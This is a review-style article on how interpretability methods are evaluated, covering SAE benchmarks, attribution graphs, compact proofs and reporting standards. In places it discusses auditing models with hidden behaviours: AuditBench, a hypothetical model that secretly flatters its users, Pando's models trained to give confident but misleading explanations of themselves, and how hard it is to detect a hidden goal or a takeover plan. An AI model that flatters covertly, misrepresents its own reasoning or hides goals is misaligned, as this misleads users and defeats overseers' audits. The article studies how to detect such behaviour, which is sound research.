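Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They labelled features by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum. On several forums, steering with these features did about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but prompting still did better. They also tested 100 random features with the existing descriptions and got results close to AxBench's, so the improvement probably didn't come from some other change in the set-up.

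Jørgensen and Hansen show that some SAE features steer well, while AxBench came closer to measuring how well a typical feature steers with a typical description. It is less clear that the features match LoRA, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts and the features were scored on simpler ones, which they selected partly because the SAE had good features for them. Prompting also scored higher on the simpler concepts, and LoRA might have too.

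### Does interpretability help an investigator?

People usually audit a model to predict what it will do or to discover hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) evaluates auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours. Such audits can fail even when a tool surfaces the right evidence, because the investigator may still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose a model secretly flatters its users, and an SAE lists forty active features, including "flattery". The investigator follows up "politics" instead and reports a political bias.

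In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what a tool contributes from what an investigator could learn just by asking the model. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules. Each decision came with ten pieces of information, and the rule used one to four of them. They also trained a third of the models to explain their true rule and another third to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant information. The remaining third had no training in explaining themselves.

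The investigator, a pair of language models, saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 more. In some runs it also received the output of one interpretability tool. These are the average percentages of correct predictions:

| What the investigator had besides the ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
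| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

Relevance patching, a gradient-based method that scores how much each input influenced the decision, was the only tool in the table that helped consistently. A simpler gradient method also helped, but less. When the explanations were true, asking the model worked best. Without the comparison to asking the model, relevance patching's gain of more than six points would seem to come from information available only inside the model.

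Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool could help an ideal investigator:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, measured in nats, that the tool adds to what the earlier decisions and the model's explanation already reveal about the model's next decision. A tool that adds 0.02 nats can raise the best possible accuracy by at most ten percentage points. A real investigator might also benefit from a tool that only presents known information more clearly, because it doesn't make perfect use of the information it has.

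Pando also shows that better evidence may barely improve predictions. For rules that used four pieces of information, relevance patching raised the score for naming the right ones from 34 to 57 out of 100, but prediction accuracy rose only from 57% to 61%. The investigator knew much more about which information mattered but still couldn't work out the exact cut-offs from ten examples. A benchmark based only on final predictions would miss most of the improvement in identifying the right information.

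SAE features failed at the earlier stage. Scores based on them could not distinguish the information a rule used from the information it didn't, so a better investigator would probably not have helped. One likely reason is that the SAEs were trained on the original Gemma and not on the models with the new rules. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours improving the investigator. The agent tried SAE features among many other ideas, but the final investigator scored only one or two points higher than relevance patching.

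### What built-in answers can and can't show

Pando's rules, MIB's known circuit and Chanin's artificial features all let researchers check an explanation against the truth. With an ordinary model, they can only compare one imperfect test with another. Researchers could not have discovered that a perfect SAE can do worse than a flawed one by reading plausible SAE features.

But Zhong and colleagues know only that each of their models follows a particular rule with at least 95% accuracy. They don't claim that the models contain decision trees, and a model might implement its rule in a way that nobody planned. Checking a tool against the rule tests whether the tool helps recover the model's behaviour, but the correct account of the computation remains unknown.

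Pando argues that failure on its benchmark is especially worrying because real audits are harder. This is partly convincing, since the benchmark labels every piece of information and uses short rules. But a hidden habit of flattery learned in ordinary training might use concepts the model has had for a long time, and an SAE could already have features for them. An SAE is much less likely to have features for an arbitrary rule about horsepower, added at the end by light fine-tuning. Natural behaviours could therefore be harder for gradient methods and easier for SAEs, and results on Pando can't show which effect would be larger.

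### The same method on every benchmark

| Test | What the SAE had to do | Who or what chose the features | SAE result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench, RAVEL task | Change one fact and keep the others | A mask trained on examples | 0.71 | 0.87 for supervised directions |
| SAEBench, sparse probing | Detect a concept with one feature | Labelled examples | 0.72 | 0.65 for raw dimensions |
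| MIB, city facts in Gemma | Change one fact and keep the others | A mask trained on examples | 55% | 55% for raw dimensions, 65% for supervised directions |
| MIB, science answers in Gemma | Transfer the answer | A mask trained on examples | 70% | 82% for raw dimensions, 88% for supervised directions |
| AxBench | Detect a concept | Existing descriptions | 0.695 | 0.942 for a difference in averages |
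| AxBench | Detect a concept | Labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.914 for counting words |
| AxBench | Steer the model | Existing descriptions | 0.165 | 0.894 for prompting |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Steer the model | Tagged posts, best matches only | Close to LoRA | Below prompting |
| Pando, no trained explanation | Help predict decisions | Gradients and existing descriptions | 74.9% | 75.0% with no tool |

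SAEBench and MIB reach different conclusions about raw dimensions partly because they limit the methods differently. In SAEBench's sparse probing, each method gets only one unit, so an SAE that captures a concept in a single feature beats raw dimensions if the concept is spread over forty of them. MIB's mask can select all forty, so the SAE gains no advantage from using a single feature. The tasks also differ, since detecting a concept, as in sparse probing, is easier than replacing it without side effects, as MIB requires. SAEs could therefore make concepts easier to find without separating causes any better than raw dimensions do.

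The conflict over attribution methods is harder to resolve. In Makou and colleagues' copying task, searching by ablation clearly beat a gradient-based method, while MIB's results for Qwen show the opposite. The two studies used different ablation methods, models and tasks, and nobody has run both ablation methods on the same task. The dispute over spurious correlation removal, however, is a real contradiction. Karvonen and colleagues treat a higher score as evidence of a better SAE, but in Chanin's tests a higher score sometimes indicated a worse one.

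Most of the results in the table also come from Google's public SAEs for its 2024 Gemma 2 models, so the benchmarks are less independent than they look. If those SAEs are unusually weak, or their descriptions unusually poor, the same flaw would lower scores on several benchmarks.

### Should usefulness decide?

In 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and said it was giving SAE research lower priority. According to Chanin, the team's results on a safety-related detection task agreed with earlier comparisons in which simpler methods had beaten SAEs. In one of those comparisons, ordinary classifiers beat SAE-based ones even in conditions where SAEs might have been expected to help: when training data was scarce, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data.

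The argument for judging methods by usefulness is that researchers are less likely to fool themselves. An SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the true features. Results on a practical task don't depend on how convincing the features look, and there is usually an obvious rival method to compare against. If a method repeatedly loses to a linear probe, a research team has a good reason to work on something else.

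Usefulness is a poorer measure of understanding. Prompting is the best way to steer a model in AxBench, but writing "always mention baseball" doesn't teach anyone how the model works. Understanding also doesn't always improve control, since an engineer who knows how a thermostat works is no better at setting it to 20 degrees than someone who can read the dial. Supervised methods also have an advantage because the experimenter has already named the concept. An SAE can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, but neither of AxBench's tasks measures this.

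Jørgensen and Hansen defend SAEs on similar grounds. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and don't recommend it for products. They value it because it can confirm a feature's label. If a feature represents baseball, steering with it should make the model talk about baseball.

A fairer test of understanding would use a task where the shortcuts fail. Pando's models with misleading explanations come close, because asking them makes predictions worse. Even on these models, Zhong and colleagues found that a program could get 78.5% by taking a majority vote over a sample of decision trees that fit the ten examples. Relevance patching got 78.7%. The program had to be told in advance that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of a real model would not know.

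## Does explaining the parts explain what the whole model does?

Researchers can describe a neuron, feature or attention head well without knowing how the model combines it with thousands of others to produce an answer. Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in March 2025, are probably the best-known attempt to trace that whole process in a commercial model. The graphs gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

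### Tracing one answer through a substitute

In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations from themselves, whereas a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP block and predicts what comes out. Its features can therefore stand in for the block's computation. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can write to the output of that layer's MLP block and every later one. The predicted output at layer n is

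ŷₙ = W₁→ₙ a₁ + W₂→ₙ a₂ + … + Wₙ→ₙ aₙ

where aₖ lists the activations of the features at layer k, and Wₖ→ₙ holds the weights with which they write to layer n.

The replacement model is the original model with its MLP blocks swapped for the transcoder. For a small 18-layer research model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder (10 million features) had the same top next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens.

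To study a single prompt, researchers make the replacement model match the original exactly by freezing the attention patterns at their original values and adding an error node for each block, equal to the block's real output minus the transcoder's prediction. The exact match is no evidence for the explanation, because the error nodes contain whatever the features missed. A transcoder with no features would also match exactly, with everything in the error nodes.

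An attribution graph shows how the prompt's tokens, the active features and the error nodes influence one another and the output. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines two scores that measure how much of the graph depends on errors. Completeness is the average share of a node's inputs that come from features or tokens instead of errors, weighted by each node's influence on the output. Replacement is the share of influence on the output that an analyst can trace back to the prompt through features alone.

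Suppose the output depends on a chain of three steps, and 10% of the input to each step comes from an error node. Completeness is 90%, but replacement is 0.9³, or 73%. With ten steps, completeness is still 90%, but replacement falls to 35%. An explanation can therefore account for most of the input to each step but less than half of the path from question to answer.

Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs fit this pattern. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Ordinary transcoders, which write to only one layer each, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Graphs from ordinary transcoders tend to have longer chains, averaging 3.7 steps on another prompt, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder. Multiplying the completeness scores along chains of those lengths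 would give about 0.40 for ordinary transcoders and 0.60 for the cross-layer transcoder.

Full graphs can have millions of connections, so researchers prune them. On a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default setting, which keeps the fewest nodes that together carry 80% of the influence, left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. A stricter setting left 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same default. The simplified diagrams in Anthropic's papers leave out still more. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't score those diagrams, because they omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that activate on arithmetic prompts.

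### What a quarter of the prompts means

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. In one successful case, the prompt was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features in the real model with California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento". The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was only part of the explanation.

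The "quarter" is the researchers' own estimate of how often they got satisfying insight, which they say is difficult to quantify precisely. They set no formal standard for what counted as satisfying, and they chose the prompts themselves rather than randomly sampling what people ask Haiku. They also warn that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure therefore roughly measures how often someone who looks will find something worth reporting, and doesn't mean that the researchers explained a quarter of Haiku's behaviour.

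Some failures don't show up in the scores. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction comes from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to that word. The method takes attention patterns as given, so leaving them unexplained doesn't count as an error, and a graph can have high completeness while missing the main step. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) began to address this with a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features.

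Nobody seems to have published a newer count of the same kind. The nearest figures from 2026 are graph scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports 0.83 and 0.54 for simplified graphs, but from only five prompts. *CLT-Forge*'s high scores don't show that the success rate has risen above a quarter, since both models are small and nobody judged how many of the graphs gave satisfying insight.

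### The right output by the wrong route

Error nodes show where a substitute's outputs differ from the model's, but not whether the substitute reaches the same outputs in a different way. Researchers call the match between the two computations mechanistic faithfulness, and *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how it can fail.

The model in his example replaces every number in a list with its absolute value. It needs two neurons per number:

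|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU turns negative values into zero. A transcoder trained on random lists learned this method. Olah then made a single list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognised this list and wrote out all three 1s at once. The original model doesn't treat the list as special, but the extra feature let the transcoder handle it with one active feature instead of three, which the penalty on active features rewards.

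The difference matters when an input changes. Suppose the extra feature's activation is the sum of the first three numbers minus 2, and the feature writes that value in all three places. For (1, 1, 1) it writes (1, 1, 1), which is correct. For (0.5, 1, 1) it writes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), but the original model gives (0.5, 1, 1). If no other feature corrects this error, an analyst studying the substitute would wrongly conclude that the model's second output depends on its first input.

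Olah found that he could remove the extra feature by also training the transcoder to match the model's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original model, each output responds only to its own input, so a feature that ties three of them together produces the wrong Jacobian. He presents these results as preliminary and with low confidence. He also suspects that a transcoder for a real language model shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly, because superposition would blur it.

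The toy model proves that the problem is possible, but not that it is common. Ameisen and colleagues have more direct evidence from their 18-layer model. They made the same changes in the original and in the corrected substitute and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably in later layers. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. The graphs are therefore useful for identifying what matters, but poor at predicting precise effects many layers away.

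The researchers' checks on individual graphs are also weaker than they look. Because of how the interventions work, changing a feature affects its immediate neighbours almost exactly as the graph predicts, even if the graph is wrong about all the later effects. Only those later effects test the graph, and the answer "Sacramento" is good evidence because it is one of them.

A substitute can even score better by being less faithful. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from ordinary transcoders contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer graph collapses them into the first layer. Shorter chains generally raise the replacement score and make the graph easier to read. But if the real model strengthens "Copenhagen" layer by layer, the cross-layer graph leaves that process out.

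Analysts who read a model's own neurons avoid this problem because they don't use a substitute. Cammarata complains that analysts who do use one usually ignore the original network. But neuron descriptions can still be wrong, and even correct ones may not add up to an explanation of the whole model.

### Pointed objects and socks

Neel Nanda objects to Cammarata's essay because, according to Hindustan Times, he worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture even if researchers can make sense of some of what a neuron does. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

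An analyst who read each neuron separately would find nothing alarming about either pointed objects or socks. The example is contrived, but the number of combinations is a real difficulty. The 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs, and a behaviour could depend on twenty neurons instead of two.

A combination can affect the model only if a later part of the model responds to it, and an analyst can study that part too. If a later neuron fires only when the other two both fire, a correct description of it would mention pointed objects and socks. Nanda's worry is more serious if many neurons share the response, so that each reflects it only slightly, or if the combination never occurs in the text that analysts use to write their descriptions.

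Imperfect descriptions add a problem of their own. Suppose a behaviour depends on 20 neurons, and each description is right with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 are right is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

To have a 90% chance of getting all 20 right, the analyst would need each description to be right with a probability of about 0.995. (This 0.9 is not Cammarata's 90%, which is the share of neuron poles with one main job and doesn't measure how often descriptions are correct.)

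### Do the errors compound?

The 12% figure assumes that the errors are independent, but there is good reason to doubt this. Cammarata recommends studying each neuron, how neurons relate to one another, and how data flows through them. If analysts do this, neighbouring explanations constrain one another, like crossing words in a crossword. A neuron labelled "Texas" should help to activate "Austin" and not "Boston", so a wrong label will often conflict with the labels around it. The network would then get easier to understand as more of its neurons were explained.

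This could make a large difference. Suppose that in 85% of behaviours the analyst has mapped the neighbourhood well, and each description is right with a probability of 0.99. In the other 15%, the probability is only 0.39. The average is still 0.9, but the probability that all 20 descriptions of a randomly chosen behaviour are right is now

0.85 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.15 × 0.39²⁰ ≈ 0.70

The analyst fully explains about 70% of behaviours instead of 12%, with the same average accuracy, but she has almost no chance of fully explaining any behaviour in the remaining 15%. This helps someone who wants to understand as much as possible, but is much less useful to someone looking for a dangerous behaviour, which could well be in the part of the model that nobody has mapped.

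A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives some direct evidence that a feature's neighbours help explain it. It describes two features that both seem to be about the colour green but have completely different effects on later features. One of them connects to features for writing colour codes in web pages. Showing these connections to a language model also made it modestly better at predicting which feature would change the output on a given prompt.

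Results on addition are less encouraging. Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so they knew when it fired. They had made numerous mistakes when they labelled the same features from examples of text. For instance, one feature fires when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, but they had labelled it as firing on any sum ending in 5. That label fits the neighbouring labels quite well, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. Checking labels against one another therefore catches absurd errors better than labels that are slightly too broad.

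In Redwood Research's tests of induction heads, the errors in the parts compounded almost exactly as independent errors would. Multiplying the standard account's separate scores for queries, keys and values gives 36%, and testing all three claims together recovered 35% of the loss. For the most detailed account, both figures were 86%. Recovered loss isn't the probability that a description is right, and the tests covered one mechanism in a two-layer model, so the match may not hold elsewhere. It is still a reason not to assume that errors in separately tested explanations will offset one another when the explanations are combined.

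### What an average can hide

Nearly all the scores for neurons, features and circuits are averages over some set of inputs. An average-case criterion measures how well an explanation does on typical inputs, while a worst-case criterion measures how badly it could do on any input. The same explanation can pass one criterion and fail the other.

Suppose a model does something harmful on one prompt in a million and behaves normally on the rest. An explanation that covers only the normal behaviour is right 99.9999% of the time. If an analyst tests it on 10,000 random prompts, there is about a 1% chance that any of them triggers the harmful behaviour. She would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In a service that handles ten million prompts a day, the harmful behaviour would occur about ten times a day.

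The unexplained part of a model also probably varies in size from prompt to prompt. In one test by Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features behind the refusal. They weren't surprised, because the transcoder had been trained on ordinary text. But auditors are especially interested in unusual prompts like this one, and a high average completeness is little evidence that the model's behavior on them has been explained.

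Lindsey and colleagues draw the same conclusion about safety audits. They think their method could catch a problem by luck but would very likely miss the computation that matters. Finding nothing, they say, would justify only "a very modest update" against the possibility that a model is dangerous.

Bayes' theorem shows how modest. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden goal, and her method would detect such a goal a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, her suspicion should fall to

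(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

With a method that detected 99% of hidden goals, it would fall to about 0.1%. A method that succeeds a quarter of the time can be excellent for making discoveries, but when it finds nothing, that is very little evidence that nothing is there.

### Proving a minimum

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of models to prove mathematical guarantees about their performance. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP blocks, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They found that the head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to.

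Running the model on all 16.8 million possible sequences proves how accurate it is without requiring any understanding of how it works. But this takes a lot of computing and soon becomes impossible with longer sequences or larger vocabularies. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing that some cases don't need separate checks. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and its quality by the accuracy it guarantees.

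| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, only a check of every sequence | 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The model's division into separate paths | 2²⁵, or about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Most of the explanation | 2²¹, or about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with a cruder way of combining parts | 2²¹, or about 2 million | 34.9% |

The models' real accuracy is the same in every row. The proof in the second row checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, because each model's structure guarantees that it will be right on a more varied sequence if it is right on all the related simpler ones. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it can guarantee by less than five percentage points. Cutting the length by another factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by a further 25 points,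 because the shorter proof treats all sufficiently small numbers alike, and the models do so only approximately.

The guarantee falls because the proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Ordinary ablation can be a much weaker test. When they set the effect of a number's position on attention to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so by that test position doesn't matter. A proof can leave position out only if it also shows that the effect is too small to change an answer.

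The last two rows of the table show how much depends on the way parts combine. Suppose two parts of a model contribute to the right answer's lead over a wrong one, and both depend on the same number in the sequence. If that number is 10, they contribute 3 and −2. If it is 20, they contribute −2 and 3. The lead is 1 in both cases, so the model is always right. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately gets −2 − 2 = −4 and can't show that the model is ever right. It fails even though its range for each part is exact, because it ignores the connection between them. In the real models, a method that kept track of some of these connections raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

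The tightness of the bound can also be used to grade the explanation. Among proofs that used the same simplification of attention, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that fitted the simplification more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs partly because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. An analyst can't get a good result by including everything, which would make the proof long, or by giving a simple but false explanation, which would make the guarantee low.

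Even a guarantee of this kind doesn't rule out a rare behaviour. The proof uses pessimistic assumptions about the unexplained parts of the model, but it bounds only the average accuracy over all sequences. The 95.31% minimum allows errors on nearly 790,000 sequences and doesn't identify which. To rule out a particular failure, researchers would have to prove a bound on that failure.

The method's main obstacle is that small errors can add up in the worst case. Gross and colleagues could approximate the models' attention calculation as a whole with little error. But when they approximated each matrix behind it separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a real network. If so,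 a model could be reliable for reasons that no short proof can capture, and a worst-case standard would reject good explanations of it. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for arguments about what typically happens.

Gross and colleagues confirmed their results on another 604 models that found the largest number in sequences of other lengths, but these models were equally simple, and the researchers learned nothing fundamentally new about them from the proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* cites two later papers on the approach and notes that it can in principle grade any explanation of a model's mechanism. There is no sign yet of a useful guarantee for a full language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token prompts, too many to check one by one. A short proof would require an explanation of dozens of layers that also accounts for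 how their errors combine.

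## What should a claim about how much is explained have to report?

In 2023 and 2024, two research teams published conflicting explanations of the same behaviour in neural networks that learn group operations. One such operation is finding the single rearrangement of objects that has the same effect as two rearrangements in a row. Both papers passed peer review. A third team later found that each explanation was partly right, but that nobody could compare them directly because the two teams had used different experimental methods.

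*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that the field needs auditing standards as well as peer review. Stricter review of either paper might not have settled the matter, because settling it took a framework that covered both explanations. Two papers that each claim to explain 90% of a behaviour could be just as hard to compare.

Several groups have proposed what a researcher should have to show. They agree that a high score isn't enough but disagree about what else is needed.

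### Could the explanation have turned out wrong?

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) proposes three standards for interpretability claims. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if repeated runs find the same mechanism and the interpretation still holds on unfamiliar inputs. It is predictive if it correctly forecasts what the model will do in untested conditions.

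The main example is a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model write a masculine word might represent "doctor" or "male". Both labels predict every activation on that data, so either would get a perfect score. Their predictions differ only for sentences such as one in which the doctor is a woman. If the neuron fires there, the model is choosing gender by profession. If it doesn't fire, it represents gender and isn't evidence of bias.

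Lee and colleagues also judge four families of methods, including concept bottleneck models and probing. A concept bottleneck model has to reach its answer through concepts that experts have chosen, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray. Probing uses classifiers such as AxBench's linear probe.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
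| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Reading attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These verdicts are rough, because the same method can produce both good and bad claims. An analyst could say that a feature "fires on baseball but not on cricket", which is easy to refute, or that the same feature "has something to do with sport", which is almost impossible to refute. The table also leaves out circuits and neuron descriptions. For a reported share, it would be more informative to know how many of the explanations behind it made a prediction that could have failed.

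Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and make falsifiability part of the definition of the field. On their view, an explanation that no test could refute doesn't count as a result in mechanistic interpretability. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they address how to choose between valid explanations, comparing methods by their explanatory virtues, the qualities that make one explanation better than another. This could help with cases like the XOR network, in which two separate circuits gave every answer correctly. But a virtue such as simplicity may favour the explanation that people find easiest to grasp, and Lan and colleagues warn that models don't necessarily learn simple, elegant algorithms.

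Analysts can also make a prediction look better by adjusting it after they see the results. To prevent this, Bugaud proposes in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* that analysts register a prediction before generating the test data and check it on models they haven't examined. They would then change the supposed mechanism by different amounts to see whether the effect grows accordingly, and test the claim under unfamiliar conditions. This would be a good test of a redescribed neuron such as Cammarata's V-shape detector, because he chose the new label after seeing which images activated the neuron.

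### Does each step match, or only the answer?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate two meanings of "faithfulness". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same answers as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Most circuit scores, including the 87% for the name circuit, measure only behavioural faithfulness.

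Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, turn the second meaning into four requirements, which they call axioms. The analyst divides the model and the explanation into the same number of steps. She also supplies two translations, one from the model's activations into the explanation's terms and one back again. This allows four comparisons:

| What the explanation replaces | Do the internal states match? | Does the model give the same answer? |
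|---|---|---|
| Every step from the input up to a given point | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |
| One step, after the model has done the earlier ones | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |

Each comparison gives an error rate, the share of test inputs on which the match fails. Checking steps one at a time isn't enough, because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps fails on a different 5% of inputs, the whole chain could fail on every input.

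Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small transformer that reads a logical formula and decides whether any combination of true and false values for its variables would make it true. In their explanation, the first block reads the formula into a list of clauses. Then 34 neurons in the second block check different combinations of values, and the model answers yes if any of these neurons is active enough. They wrote two versions of what the neurons check:

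| Version | Error rate for the neurons' states | Error rate for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Simpler rules | 30.9% | 0.29% |

A researcher who looked only at answers would choose the simpler rules, although they get the neurons' states wrong far more often.

Even these error rates depend on whether errors are counted per state or per neuron. To match the model's state, the explanation has to be right about all 34 neurons at once. If errors on different neurons were independent, the simpler rules would be right about 98.9% of the time for each neuron and the decision trees about 99.4%, a gap that would look trivial.

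The definition of a match can matter even more. Palumbo and colleagues also tested an older explanation of a network that does modular addition, the kind of addition used on a clock face. The error rate was 0.03% when they counted internal states with the same later effects as equal, but 100% when they instead compared the numbers at the second step, rounded to one decimal place.

The axioms require the analyst to provide evidence as well as an explanation, and this evidence is easy to collect for small models. The axioms would be hard to apply to a list of neuron descriptions, because a list has no sequence of steps to compare with the model's.

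### Does the sentence claim more than the number supports?

Mechanistic Validity is an online framework for judging claims about circuits. Its published criteria list no author, so readers can judge them only by the arguments given.

Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* warns of a gradual drift in wording. A researcher finds that ablating an attention head changes the answer, then calls the head a "name mover", and a few sentences later writes that the model solves the task by moving names. The first statement is about a part, the second about a procedure and the third about what the whole model computes, and each step needs further evidence. The framework requires researchers to declare the level of a claim before collecting evidence. They should also write "a circuit" rather than "the circuit", and name the search procedure, unless a second procedure has found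 much the same circuit.

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I2 — Sufficiency* covers claims that a set of components is enough for a behaviour. A researcher making such a claim has to report how she isolated the components, what share of the full model's score they recovered, and whether that share met a threshold she had set in advance. If she didn't run the test, she has to say so. The suggested threshold is 70%, and the three published circuits listed for reference all pass it, at 87%, 89.5% and 93%. Passing doesn't prove much by itself, since a circuit that recovers 90% on one task might recover 85% on an unrelated one. A fixed threshold also gives researchers a reason to aim for it, and Mahale cites work showing that people can inflate two common circuit scores without changing the model's predictions or the explanation.

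In this framework, a score's meaning therefore depends on its controls. For an example score of 0.48, Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* lists four controls: the score for a random vector, the score for an untrained model, the result on a different task, and how often the result recurs with other random seeds.

The framework also makes the mistake it warns against. It treats the 76.9% for copy suppression as a share of cases and concludes that the other 23.1% of cases are unexplained, but the figure is a share of one head's average effect. Even people who write rules for careful reporting can misread a percentage, so researchers should state what it is a percentage of in the same sentence.

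Researchers who make a causal claim should also report the assumptions behind it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions its causal conclusions required. They had chosen the ten deliberately, but two people who coded 30 papers also found no such sections. Some of the other counts from that coding depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu want researchers to state whether a claim is causal, how the experiment identifies the cause, and what it assumes. They also want researchers to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. An ablation study, for example, may assume that the replacement activations don't put the model in a state it never normally enters.

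Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions of evaluation and a protocol that integrates them. Their advice to compare a chosen set of components with random sets fits well with the other proposals. This agreement is not fully independent, because Fazl Barez also co-wrote the papers by Lan and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues.

### Checking the reports

Reporting rules achieve little if nobody checks the reports. Lan and colleagues propose a shared website where researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms of particular experiments at any time. Much of this material now gets lost in chat servers and social media threads. Researchers would use the material to write guidelines, which others could challenge with evidence. The site would also record the assumptions and results each claim depends on, and warn people following the claim if someone disproved one of them.

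They illustrate an audit with an imaginary study of a model that reads patients' descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The audit finds no problems with the prompts, controls or replication. But the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent", and some components that looked important by that measure have little effect on the gap between the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent".

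Restoring a component can raise an answer's probability without changing the gap between its raw score and that of a competing answer. Suppose the raw scores for "urgent", "not urgent" and "unclear" are 2, 1 and 3, which gives "urgent" a probability of 24%. If restoring a component lowers the score for "unclear" to 0, the probability of "urgent" rises to 67%, but its score is still 1 higher than the score for "not urgent".

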